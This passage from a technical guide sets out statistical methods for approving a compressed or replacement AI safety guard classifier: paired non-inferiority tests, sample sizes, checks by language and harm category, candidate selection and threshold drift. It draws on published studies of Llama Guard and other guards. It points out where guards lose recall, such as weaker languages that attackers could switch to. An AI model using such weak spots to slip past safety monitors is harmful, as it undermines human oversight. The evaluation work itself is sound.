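Both 5% and 2.5% have precedents. Tests of generic drugs use 5% on each side, as do Hengelbrock and colleagues. The HIV example used 1.96, the critical value for 2.5%. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a non-inferiority formula with α/2 in place of α, so an α of 5% means a one-sided test at 2.5%.

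A successor that is worse by exactly the margin would pass one time in twenty at the 5% level and one time in forty at the 2.5% level. The stricter level requires about 27% more prompts for the same power (the chance that an acceptable successor passes). That seems worthwhile for a classifier that protects against serious harm. The operator does not need a stricter level just because there are two tests, since a successor has to pass both and the second test cannot make an unacceptable one more likely to pass.

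Adding data after a failed test and testing again gives the successor a second chance to pass. If an operator tests 4,000 prompts at the 5% level, fails, and then adds 4,000 more and tests all 8,000, a successor that is worse by exactly the margin passes about 8% of the time rather than 5%. An operator who wants to look at the results more than once needs an anytime-valid method.

### When there are few disagreements

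The simple formula can be badly wrong when *b* or *c* is small. Suppose a quantized guard has one new miss and no new catches on 300 harmful prompts. The difference and its standard error are both 0.33 points, and the upper limit is 0.88 points, so the guard passes if the margin is one point.

Suppose this guard adds new misses on 1% of harmful prompts and catches nothing that its predecessor missed. About 20% of the time, it would have no more than one new miss in 300 prompts and would pass. The test's actual error rate is therefore about 20% instead of 5%. When the number of new misses is low by chance, the formula underestimates both the difference and its standard error.

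Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, avoids this by calculating the standard error as if the true difference were equal to the margin. In the notation used here, the test statistic is

*Z* = (*b* − *c* − *n*δ) / √(*n*[2*p* − δ(1 + δ)]),

where *p* is the best estimate of the new-miss rate if the true difference is δ. It is the larger solution of

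2*n* *p*² − [*b* + *c* + (2*n* + *b* − *c*)δ] *p* + *b*δ(1 + δ) = 0.

The successor passes at the 5% level if *Z* is below −1.645. To find the upper limit, the operator tries different values of δ until *Z* equals −1.645. For the guard with one new miss in 300, the limit is 1.5 points, so the guard fails. The correction is tiny when there are many disagreements. In the main example, it raises the upper limit for misses from 0.92 to 0.93 points and barely changes the limit for false alarms.

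Tango simulated trials with a ten-point margin in which the new treatment was worse by exactly that much. With 30 pairs and every disagreement going against the new treatment, it wrongly passed the simple test in almost 19% of trials and Tango's test in about 4%. With 80 pairs, it still wrongly passed the simple test in almost 9%.

Hengelbrock and colleagues found much less difference between the methods. When no data were missing, all the methods had error rates close to 5%, even with small samples. But the two results in each simulated pair disagreed roughly a sixth to a third of the time, and in both directions. The simple formula performs poorly when disagreements are rare and mostly in one direction, as they may be for a port or a mildly quantized guard. Tango's interval is therefore the better default. Medical statisticians also use it to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients,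 according to *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

Tango's interval is an approximation, so an exact method is safer when there are only a handful of disagreements. Exact calculations are easy for McNemar's test, because each disagreement is equally likely to go either way if the error rates are equal. They are harder with a non-inferiority margin, because the split then depends on the disagreement rate ρ. If the miss rate rises by one point, new misses make up 62.5% of disagreements when ρ is 4%, but 55% when ρ is 10%. An exact non-inferiority test therefore has to calculate its type I error rate for every possible ρ and keep the highest one within the chosen limit.

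A cruder exact method ignores the new catches. The miss rate cannot rise by more than the rate of new misses, so an exact binomial upper limit on the rate of new misses also limits the increase. For one new miss in 300, that limit is 1.6 percentage points. This method needs no special software, but it wastes data when new catches are common.

### How many prompts are enough

To pass, a successor's observed difference has to be at least *z*α standard errors below the margin, where *z*α is 1.645 at the 5% level. The true difference has to be further below it, to leave room for bad luck. For 80% power, the additional distance is *z*β = 0.84 standard errors. Setting the sum equal to the gap between the true difference and the margin gives

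*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × (ρ − *d*²) / (δ − *d*)²,

where (*z*α + *z*β)² is about 6.18 and *d* is now the true difference. The table applies the formula to the example's disagreement rates of 4% on harmful prompts and 0.6% on harmless ones.

| True change in the error rate | Misses, 1-point margin | Misses, 0.5-point margin | False alarms, 0.2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fall by 0.4 points, false alarms by 0.1 | 1,260 | 3,050 | 4,120 |
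| No change | 2,470 | 9,890 | 9,270 |
| Misses rise by 0.4 points, false alarms by 0.1 | 6,870 | 247,000 | 37,100 |

With the one-point margin, an operator who assumes no change will plan for 2,470 harmful prompts. If the successor is really 0.4 points worse, the test needs almost three times as many. With a 0.5-point margin and the same 0.4-point decline, it needs 247,000, because the successor is only 0.1 points from the limit. In that case, improving the successor probably takes less work than collecting enough prompts to show that it is within the margin.

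The 4,000 prompts in the example were therefore too few. With that many prompts, a successor whose true increase is 0.4 points passes the one-point test only about 60% of the time. The operator also has to allow for the second test, because if the tests of misses and false alarms each have 80% power and use separate prompts, a good successor passes both only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% increases that chance to 81%.

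The VISIT STROKE study, described by Hengelbrock and colleagues, provides a rough check on the formula. One neurologist assesses each stroke patient at the bedside, and another does so by video on the same day. The planners assumed no true difference in the share of correct assessments, 20% disagreement, a five-point margin and a 5% error level. The formula gives 495 patients, while the planners' more precise method gave 507. If the two assessments disagreed 32% of the time, 507 patients would give only 63% power.

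An operator should measure the disagreement rate in a pilot before fixing the sample size. Counting only the total number of disagreements, *b* + *c*, keeps the operator from learning which classifier is performing better. If verdicts on near-duplicate prompts tend to change together, the operator must also multiply the required sample size by the design effect.

### What published claims about compressed models leave out

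Singh examined how well developers support claims that compressed language models are as good as the originals. The study covers general benchmarks rather than safety classifiers, but the paired test is the same, with right and wrong answers in place of caught and missed prompts.

The first part of the study collects 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and its compressed version on one task. They come from public records of individual answers and cover models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median disagreement rate, here the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, was 12.0%. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, less than a fifth as large. Accuracy did not change in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these some individual answers did.

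This ratio of about five should not be used to estimate disagreement between guards, because it depends on the number of questions. Two equally accurate models that disagree on 12% of 200 questions will differ in accuracy by more than 1.6 points half the time by chance. That alone makes the disagreement rate about seven times the typical net change. With 20,000 questions and the same disagreement rate, the ratio would be about 70. More than three quarters of Singh's comparisons cover a single subject from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and many of these have only one or two hundred questions.

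The comparisons are more useful as evidence of how often tests are inconclusive. Singh separated 1,398 comparisons of mostly older models, compressed by volunteers, from 309 comparisons of newer models compressed by Red Hat and Neural Magic. The results were inconclusive in 69% of the older group and 78% of the newer one, meaning they neither established equivalence within two points nor showed a significant difference.

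In the second part of the study, Singh audited 17 published claims from research papers, model cards and software documentation, and excluded one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. None of the other 16 sources stated a margin in advance, and none released individual answers for the tasks in its claim. Five reported too little for Singh to assess the size of the test, or used a measure that the method could not handle.

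For the remaining 11 comparisons, Singh calculated how many questions an equivalence test with a two-point margin would require. No source reported its disagreement rate, so Singh estimated it from similar comparisons in the first part. Ten of the 11 had enough questions. The paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method used 1,838, but the estimate called for 2,010. Most of the developers had therefore collected enough data for the equivalence test but had not run it.

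Singh had earlier reported four inadequate tests instead of one. That count used the largest difference each source reported as its margin. Singh withdrew it because those differences were measured results, not tolerances chosen beforehand.

Singh also ran a controlled experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, two four-bit methods that use a sample of text to determine how to round a model's weights. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different samples, and tested them on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. The clearer evidence comes from MMLU, because the gaps in mathematics were often too small to resolve with 1,000 questions. A test result therefore applies only to the quantized file that was tested, and a file made later with the same method and a new sample needs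 its own test.

### A correction to the sample-size table

Singh provides a table of the number of questions needed to show equivalence within two points, with 80% power and no true difference. The formula is the one given above with *d* = 0:

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × ρ / δ².

This is correct for non-inferiority, but it appears to give only 60% power for equivalence. With this many questions, the observed difference has a 20% chance of being too close to the upper margin and a 20% chance of being too close to the lower one. Either result fails TOST, so only 60% of tests pass. To reach 80%, the planner must limit the chance of failure to 10% on each side. This means replacing the quantile for β = 0.20, which is 0.84, with the one for β/2 = 0.10, which is 1.28, and it increases *n* by 39%.

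Singh's appendix on the method explains why α needs a one-sided quantile but does not discuss β. The β/2 version appears in other fields, such as in the neuroscience paper *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. Singh's shorter formula uses β, as does the equivalence formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

The table below shows some of Singh's figures at the median disagreement rate for each benchmark. The last column is calculated with β/2.

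| Benchmark | Comparisons | Median disagreement | Singh's *n* | *n* for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 24 | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24 | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 23 | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1,311 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
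| All benchmarks | 1,707 | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The correction does not affect Singh's main point about the table, that the required number of questions depends on disagreement, not difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions. The correction also does not affect the advantage of pairing. Singh calculates that, over all benchmarks, two independent samples would need 4.2 times as many questions as a paired test.

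Using β/2 does change one result of the audit. Singh classed the GPTQ paper as borderline because its 1,838 questions exceeded the 1,364 needed if the disagreement rate was at the lower quartile of similar comparisons. With β/2, that requirement rises to about 1,890, so the test is too small at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. If the paper claimed only that GPTQ was not worse, Singh's original classification would stand. The other ten tests are large enough either way.

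Singh recommends that developers state a margin, run the paired test, report disagreement next to the net change, compare their sample size with the required size and publish individual results. For a guard, publishing the individual prompts may help attackers. The four counts in each paired table would let others repeat the basic test without revealing anything about particular prompts. A reader can calculate *b* − *c* but not *b* + *c* from the recalls on Red Hat's cards for Llama Guard 4.

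### Testing for degradation instead

Kübler and colleagues developed a test for a different purpose, detecting whether an optimized model has become worse. It is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, so the *p*-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. In the example, the probability of 88 or more heads in 160 tosses is about 0.12, which is not significant.

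They tried the test on several versions of Meta's Llama models, using about 25,000 benchmark questions for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The table below shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, is the limit that a non-inferiority test would use.

| Model and change | Accuracy lost (points) | Answers flipped | One-sided *p* | Upper 95% limit on the loss |
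|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same model run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 1.10 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | < 0.00001 | 2.09 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.52 |

The two tests give different results in the last row. The 70-billion-parameter model became significantly worse, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin because its loss is unlikely to exceed 0.52 points. The smaller model with the same change would fail. The FP8 version changed almost as many answers as that failing model but had no measurable loss, so a simple limit on flips would have passed both or failed both.

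Kübler and colleagues also suggest three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. One pools all the questions, another uses the largest drop on any benchmark, and the third, Fisher's method, combines the separate *p*-values. They flag a model if any of the three gives a *p*-value below 5%. This could raise the rate of false warnings to as much as 15%, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

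An operator needs a non-inferiority test to approve a replacement, but the degradation test is better for routine checks of changes that should have no effect, such as a new version of the serving software. The operator has no reason to accept any loss from such a change, so a significant result is a reason to look for a bug. Kübler and colleagues found one this way when a four-bit version of the larger Llama model scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%, apparently because of a fault in the serving software.

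For frequent checks, the operator can save time by leaving out prompts whose verdict never changes, since they contribute nothing to McNemar's test. To find such prompts, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The model got 5,604 of them either always right or always wrong. They then trimmed the benchmark to about half its size, and it still contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

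A trimmed set is unsuitable for approving a guard because it leaves out some flips. A new miss would be most surprising on a prompt that the predecessor always catches, but the operator would never see it if that prompt had been trimmed. Trimming also changes the meaning of the margin. If it removes half the prompts but keeps all the disagreements, a one-point increase in the full set becomes a two-point increase in the trimmed one.

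## Languages, harm categories and competing candidates

The successor in the example passes the one-point test on misses, with an upper limit of 0.92 points. That limit applies to the average over 4,000 harmful prompts, and the increase in misses for a single language or harm category can be far larger.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose 200 of the prompts are in Swahili, and these include 16 of the 88 new misses and 4 of the 72 new catches.

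| | Prompts | New misses | New catches | Change in miss rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 200 | 16 | 4 | +6.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Other languages | 3,800 | 72 | 68 | +0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| All | 4,000 | 88 | 72 | +0.4 points | 0.9 points |

Swahili accounts for 5% of the prompts but 12 of the 16 net extra misses. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If new misses fell evenly across languages, a set of 200 prompts would contain 4.4 on average, and only about two such sets in 100,000 would contain 16 or more. An operator who looks only at the bottom row would still approve the successor.

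### Meta's compressed guard, language by language

In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Meta's one-billion-parameter guard that takes up a seventh of the memory and runs on a phone. They removed four of the base model's 16 layers, stored the weights at four bits and trained the result to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard, so it differs from the original by more than quantization. In the abstract, they describe its scores as "comparable or superior" to those of the original one-billion-parameter guard.

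The table shows their results on Meta's internal test set. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful.

| Language | F1, 1B | F1, INT4 | False alarms, 1B | False alarms, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
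| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

According to the introduction, F1 and the false-alarm rate are both better in English and five of the eight other languages. The claim in the results section is only that F1 is on par or higher in five. By these figures, F1 is equal or higher in four: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. German is a fifth only if a loss of 0.004 counts as on par. The false-alarm rate rises in six of the eight languages and falls in none. The two Italian results are identical to three decimals, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

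The German F1 barely moved even though false alarms more than doubled, so the compressed guard must also have caught more harmful inputs. If half of the test inputs were harmful, then

recall = F1 × (1 + *f*) / (2 − F1),

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. On that assumption the German miss rate fell from about 21% to 17%, while the French one rose from 10% to 17%. The guard became quicker to flag in German and worse at both tasks in French.

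Fedorov and colleagues give no sample sizes, but the French false-alarm rates of all four models they tested are consistent with a set of 83 harmless inputs. If there were 83, the larger guard flagged one and the compressed guard flagged six. That difference would not be significant under McNemar's test, but 83 inputs are also too few to show parity. The pattern across languages is stronger evidence than the French result alone. All six changes outside English went in the same direction, which would happen only about 3% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

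### Newer guards show the same unevenness

More recent tables allow the same check for other replacements an operator might make. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard of that name, lists F1 by language on prompts from PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 by language on another benchmark, RTP-LX. The Qwen3Guard results below are for the guard's strict setting.

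| Benchmark | Switch | English | Average | Largest fall in a named language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 8B to Llama Guard 4 12B | 76.8 → 74.4 | 68.5 → 62.4 | French, 70.9 → 63.3 |
| PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 4B to 0.6B | 89.3 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 83.1 | Korean, 86.2 → 81.3 |
| RTP-LX | Llama Guard 3 8B to Llama Guard 4 12B | 50.0 → 37.6 | 46.6 → 41.7 | Spanish, 48.3 → 29.5 |

On PolyGuard, English lost less than any other named language in both switches. An operator who tested only in English would have estimated a one-point loss from switching to the smaller Qwen3Guard, when the average loss was three points. On RTP-LX, English lost more than twice the average and Japanese gained a point. Testing only in English can therefore underestimate or overestimate the average loss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that English benchmarks cannot certify a guard in other languages and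 reports misses and false alarms separately for its multilingual tests.

It is also hard to predict which languages will lose the most performance. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) quantized four small general-purpose models to four bits and gave them exam questions in eight languages. The larger of two Gemma 4 models lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English, while the smaller one lost 0.7 in Arabic and 4.9 in English. Soualhi attributes such differences to the models' tokenizers and training data, but did not vary either in the experiment. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization changed chat models' safety results less in English than in other languages, although English scores varied more than French ones on one test of stereotypes.

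Changes in recall can also differ by harm category. In Red Hat AI's model card for its 4-bit Llama Guard 4, average recall over 39 test sets falls by 0.8 points, but recall on a set of stereotypes falls by 4.9 points, from 0.419 to 0.370. Recall falls by 1.5 to 2.2 points on each of four other sets about hateful or toxic language (DynaHate, HateCheck, Hatemoji Check and ToxiGen). The average drop is 2.4 points across these five sets and about half a point across the other 34. Red Hat AI's card for the 8-bit version shows almost no change on the same five.

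Those five sets were grouped after the fact, so the grouping should count as a hypothesis to test on new prompts. Among 39 sets, some will look bad by chance. The 8-bit version's worst result is a drop from 0.34 to 0.31 on a set about physical safety, which would be a difference of three prompts if the set contained 100. The operator therefore has to choose the slices before running the test.

### Requiring every slice to pass

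An operator who approves a successor only if it passes in every slice can run each test at the full 5% level. The tests need to be stricter if the operator will act on any single success. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can reach 40%, so statisticians often apply the Bonferroni correction and run each at 0.5%.

This procedure is an intersection-union test. For each slice *s*, let *dₛ* be the change in the miss rate and δₛ the margin. The successor is unacceptable if *dₛ* ≥ δₛ in at least one slice. The operator computes the non-inferiority *p*-value for each slice and approves the successor only if the largest is at most 0.05.

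Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give the short proof in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. An unacceptable successor is too much worse in at least one slice. It passes that slice's test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other tests as well can only lower its chance of approval. The argument works for any number of slices, whether or not their results are correlated. The earlier requirement to pass on both misses and false alarms is the same test with two parts.

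The guarantee covers only the decision to approve. If the operator also publishes an interval for each of ten languages and wants 95% confidence that all ten contain the true values, the intervals need a correction for multiple comparisons.

Under this rule, a good successor will often fail. If each of ten independent slices has 80% power, a good successor passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 97.8% power per slice. With 4% disagreement, no true change and a one-point margin, the number of harmful prompts needed per slice rises from 2,470 to about 5,350, or 53,500 across all ten.

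A good successor is more likely to pass on every slice when results are correlated between slices, as they tend to be when the operator translates the same prompts into ten languages. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 32 slices, an acceptable candidate passed 24% of the time when the slices were independent and 96% when they shared all their random variation. However, translated prompts may lack the slang and local references that make real ones difficult.

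### Slices with too few prompts

With 200 prompts in a language and 4% disagreement, the upper limit is 2.3 points even if the observed miss rates are identical. A successor with no observed change needs about 1,080 prompts to pass a one-point test. An operator who cannot collect that many has three options.

The operator can pool small slices into a larger one, such as "other African languages", but the average can then again hide a loss in one of them. Some harm categories are already pooled this way. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped the 12 hazards of a public standard into seven categories, partly because public training data on some hazards was scarce. Their physical-harm category combines violent acts with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. A successor could become much worse on biological weapons without raising that category's miss rate much.

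Partial pooling pulls each slice's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the slice is small. Suppose true changes vary between languages with a standard deviation of one point. The Swahili estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2.2²) ≈ 0.17, and the estimated increase shrinks from 6.0 points to about 1.4. The adjusted estimates are useful for ranking languages by how urgently they need more data, but they are a poor basis for approval because they rely on the assumption that no language differs much from the rest.

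If 10% of verdicts in the Swahili slice change, a successor with no real loss has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is at least 5.6 points. Low traffic might justify so wide a margin, though a small test set does not. If Swahili accounts for 50 of the service's 1,000 harmful prompts a day, a six-point rise in the miss rate means three more misses a day, within the cost calculation's limit of five. But that calculation gives the same result whether the loss is spread across many users or falls on one community, and it holds only if attackers do not switch to the weakest language. An operator who worries about either problem needs a separate limit for each slice, chosen before the data come in.

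The operator can keep the predecessor for a particular language, for example by sending Swahili prompts to the old guard and everything else to the new one. This works for languages because software can usually identify them before the guard runs. It is harder for harm categories, because a prompt isn't known to concern self-harm until a guard has classified it. The operator would have to run both guards on every message and act on the predecessor's self-harm flags, which would eliminate the savings from replacing it. The operator also needs a default guard for mixed-language prompts and language-detection errors, and the predecessor is the safer choice.

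An operator who keeps the predecessor only where the successor fails is acting on each slice's result separately, so the intersection-union argument no longer applies. If the successor were worse by exactly the margin in ten independent slices, it would wrongly replace the predecessor in at least one of them 40% of the time. To hold that risk to 5%, the operator must test each slice at 0.5%, which takes almost twice as many prompts per slice for the same power. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by returning the whole service to the old model if any slice fails.

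### How three release rules perform

Zhang and colleagues compared several approval rules in simulations where they knew each candidate's true performance. Each slice had 512 examples, and a candidate was allowed to lose up to two points in any slice. The harmful candidate lost 2.2 points in one slice and gained eight in the rest. The acceptable candidate gained one point in every slice. The table shows how often each rule approved each candidate in 20,000 trials.

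| Candidate and rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: approve if every observed loss is within two points | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful: approve unless a loss is significantly above two points | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful: approve if every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Acceptable: approve if every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

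The second rule is the "no significant difference" fallacy applied to slices. It gets worse as slices are added, because correcting for their number makes a loss in any one slice harder to declare, and any loss that isn't declared passes.

The gap between 99.7% and 2.6% is large partly because the harmful candidate is only 0.2 points over the limit, so approving it would do little more damage than approving one just inside. A candidate with a larger loss gives a fairer picture of the danger. By a normal approximation, a candidate that lost four points, twice the tolerance, in one of 32 slices would still pass the second rule about three times in four.

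The simulated scores vary about as much as the verdicts of two guards that disagree on 4% of prompts, so the last row roughly indicates the test's power for a guard with a two-point margin. With 2,048 examples per slice, the acceptable candidate passed in every configuration.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on real data, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice. No update passed in any of the ten runs, even in a set where further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The certification data held about 36 examples per digit, and the test used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie within a known range. With so few examples, a candidate needed an observed gain of about 38 percentage points to pass, which was impossible because the old network was already more than 90% accurate.

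With a three-point tolerance, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 6,660 examples per slice to pass a candidate with no observed change. The paired interval needs roughly 120 if the two classifiers disagree on 4% of examples, though Tango's version is safer when so few verdicts change. The choice of test can therefore affect the total number of examples needed more than the number of slices does.

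### Choosing among candidates

An operator usually has several candidates to choose from, since each combination of compression method, calibration sample, training checkpoint and threshold counts as one. Testing them all on the same prompts and deploying the best one invalidates the test.

Suppose an operator makes 20 compressed guards, each with a true miss rate exactly one point higher than the predecessor's, and measures each difference with a standard error of 0.32 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking guard will appear only 0.4 points worse on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one guard will pass the one-point test. The best-looking guard stands out mainly because of chance on these prompts, so its expected miss rate on new prompts is still one point higher than the predecessor's.

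Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over as many as 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. When they tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so a real search would probably release a harmful candidate less often, but the operator cannot easily tell how much less often.

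The simplest safeguard is to choose one candidate using separate development data, freeze it, and test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice. Freezing means fixing the weights, the prompt template, the threshold and the software that reads the verdict. The single test can then use the full 5% significance level.

Development data should resemble production traffic, because a benchmark can favour the wrong candidate. Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1* describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters and compares it with Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard. Averaging the weights of three checkpoints lowered the smaller guard's macro-F1 on the English benchmark from 89.3 to 89.2, but on production data raised it from 87.2% to 92.3% of the larger guard's score. Storing the weights at eight bits then did not lower the benchmark score, but lowered the production result by 1.2 points.

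The finished guard reached 99.5% of the larger guard's macro-F1 on the benchmark and 91.1% on production data. Even the 91.1% may be too high. Prem studied failures on production data to decide which training examples to add, so the final comparison was not an independent test if it used the same data.

If development data cannot settle on one candidate, the operator can take several into the final test in either of two ways.

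- **Splitting the error budget.** The operator gives each candidate a share of the 5%, fixed in advance, and may deploy any that passes at its own level. Five candidates could get 1% each, or a favourite could get 4% and the other four 0.25% each. A candidate must pass every slice at its level, but there is no further division by the number of slices. Testing at 1% takes about 62% more prompts than testing at 5% for the same power, and even 100 candidates need less than three times as many.
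- **Testing in a fixed order.** The operator ranks the candidates beforehand, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Any candidate that passed before then may go into service. To approve a bad candidate, the operator must first pass the earliest bad one in the list, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Testing candidates in a fixed order suits compression, where the operator can test an 8-bit copy first and a 4-bit copy second, then deploy the smallest one that passed. But a failure on the first candidate ends the process, so if the 8-bit copy fails because of a bug, the operator cannot go on to test the 4-bit copy with the same prompts.

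Repairing a failed candidate and retesting it on the same prompts is also a search, because the operator now knows which prompts the candidate got wrong. A repaired candidate needs new test prompts, and a series of such attempts needs its own error budget.

### How often apparent improvements are false

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured what happens when developers skip these precautions. The study covers general and clinical prediction tasks, such as screening patients from tabular records, but no safety classifiers. In each trial, a program chose the best of several updates on validation data and accepted it if it outscored the current model there. Sunaryono then scored the accepted updates on data held out from the start. An accepted update was a "false improvement" if it was no better than the current model on the held-out data.

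Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a point or less, and 0% to 4% when it was above two points. Ties count as false, which raises these figures, and an operator who wants a cheaper guard of equal quality would accept a tie. The results for small gains are still a warning for guard developers, who often choose between versions that differ by a few tenths of a point.

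Sunaryono's remedy, BRIDGE, needs no separate test set. It divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses an update on two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the roles. It combines the three sets of test results, resamples them 20,000 times to find a lower bound on the gain, and accepts the update only if this bound exceeds a margin. At most 1.7% of the updates BRIDGE accepted were false improvements.

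BRIDGE would need two changes before it could approve a replacement guard. It requires evidence of an improvement, which a quantized copy will rarely provide, so the lower bound would instead have to rule out a loss larger than a small permitted amount. BRIDGE also repeats the selection on all the data after accepting an update, so it tests the selection method, and the deployed model may differ from the ones it evaluated. The second change would be to test the exact file that the operator will deploy.

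The false-improvement rate also differs from a test's error level. A 5% level means that an unacceptable candidate passes at most 5% of the time. Sunaryono's rate is the share of approved candidates that are bad, so it also depends on how often good candidates pass. Suppose half of an operator's candidates are worse by exactly the margin and the rest are good. If good candidates pass 80% of the time, about 6% of approvals are mistakes. If the slices are so small that good candidates pass only 20% of the time, the share rises to 20%, even though each test still uses the 5% level.

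## Score thresholds and rare errors

Freezing a candidate includes freezing its threshold, so the operator has to choose the threshold before the final test. The predecessor's threshold may not work for a successor, even one that ranks prompts equally well, because the successor's scores may be on a different scale.

### Why the old threshold can fail

Developers usually measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

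AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a guard's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If compression raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. Lowering every score by the same amount reduces the rate to 0.2% but increases misses.

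In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) found in simulations that a uniform shift in scores cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the AUC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal separating the two classes. An operator can tell these cases apart by regressing the new scores on the old ones.

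Quantization can shift scores because some methods add small constant offsets inside the model. A distilled guard learns its own score scale. Calibration differs even among guards from one family. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 20 points for the smallest ShieldGemma, 12 for the middle one and 16 for the largest, so a score of 0.8 probably means something different in each.

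Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such shifts in probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with another public version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version, yet the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In the test where the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

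Nine of the ten rises came from updates to base models, and most of those updates turned the base model into a chat model. Quantizing a guard is a much smaller change, so these results are better evidence of how little the AUC shows than of how far a quantized guard's scores will move.

### Keeping the threshold or re-matching it

Keeping the old threshold needs no extra data and suits a port or a quantized copy, where a large shift in scores may point to a fault. Distilled and retrained guards normally need re-matching instead, which means moving the successor's threshold until it gives a chosen false-alarm rate, usually the predecessor's.

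Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a calibration method for security products that developers retrain constantly. Each release includes a map from raw to calibrated scores, so that a calibrated score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.5 to a rate of 0.1%. Customers who block at one score and send alerts at another can therefore keep their settings when the model is updated. Fitting the map requires only harmless inputs, which are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks.

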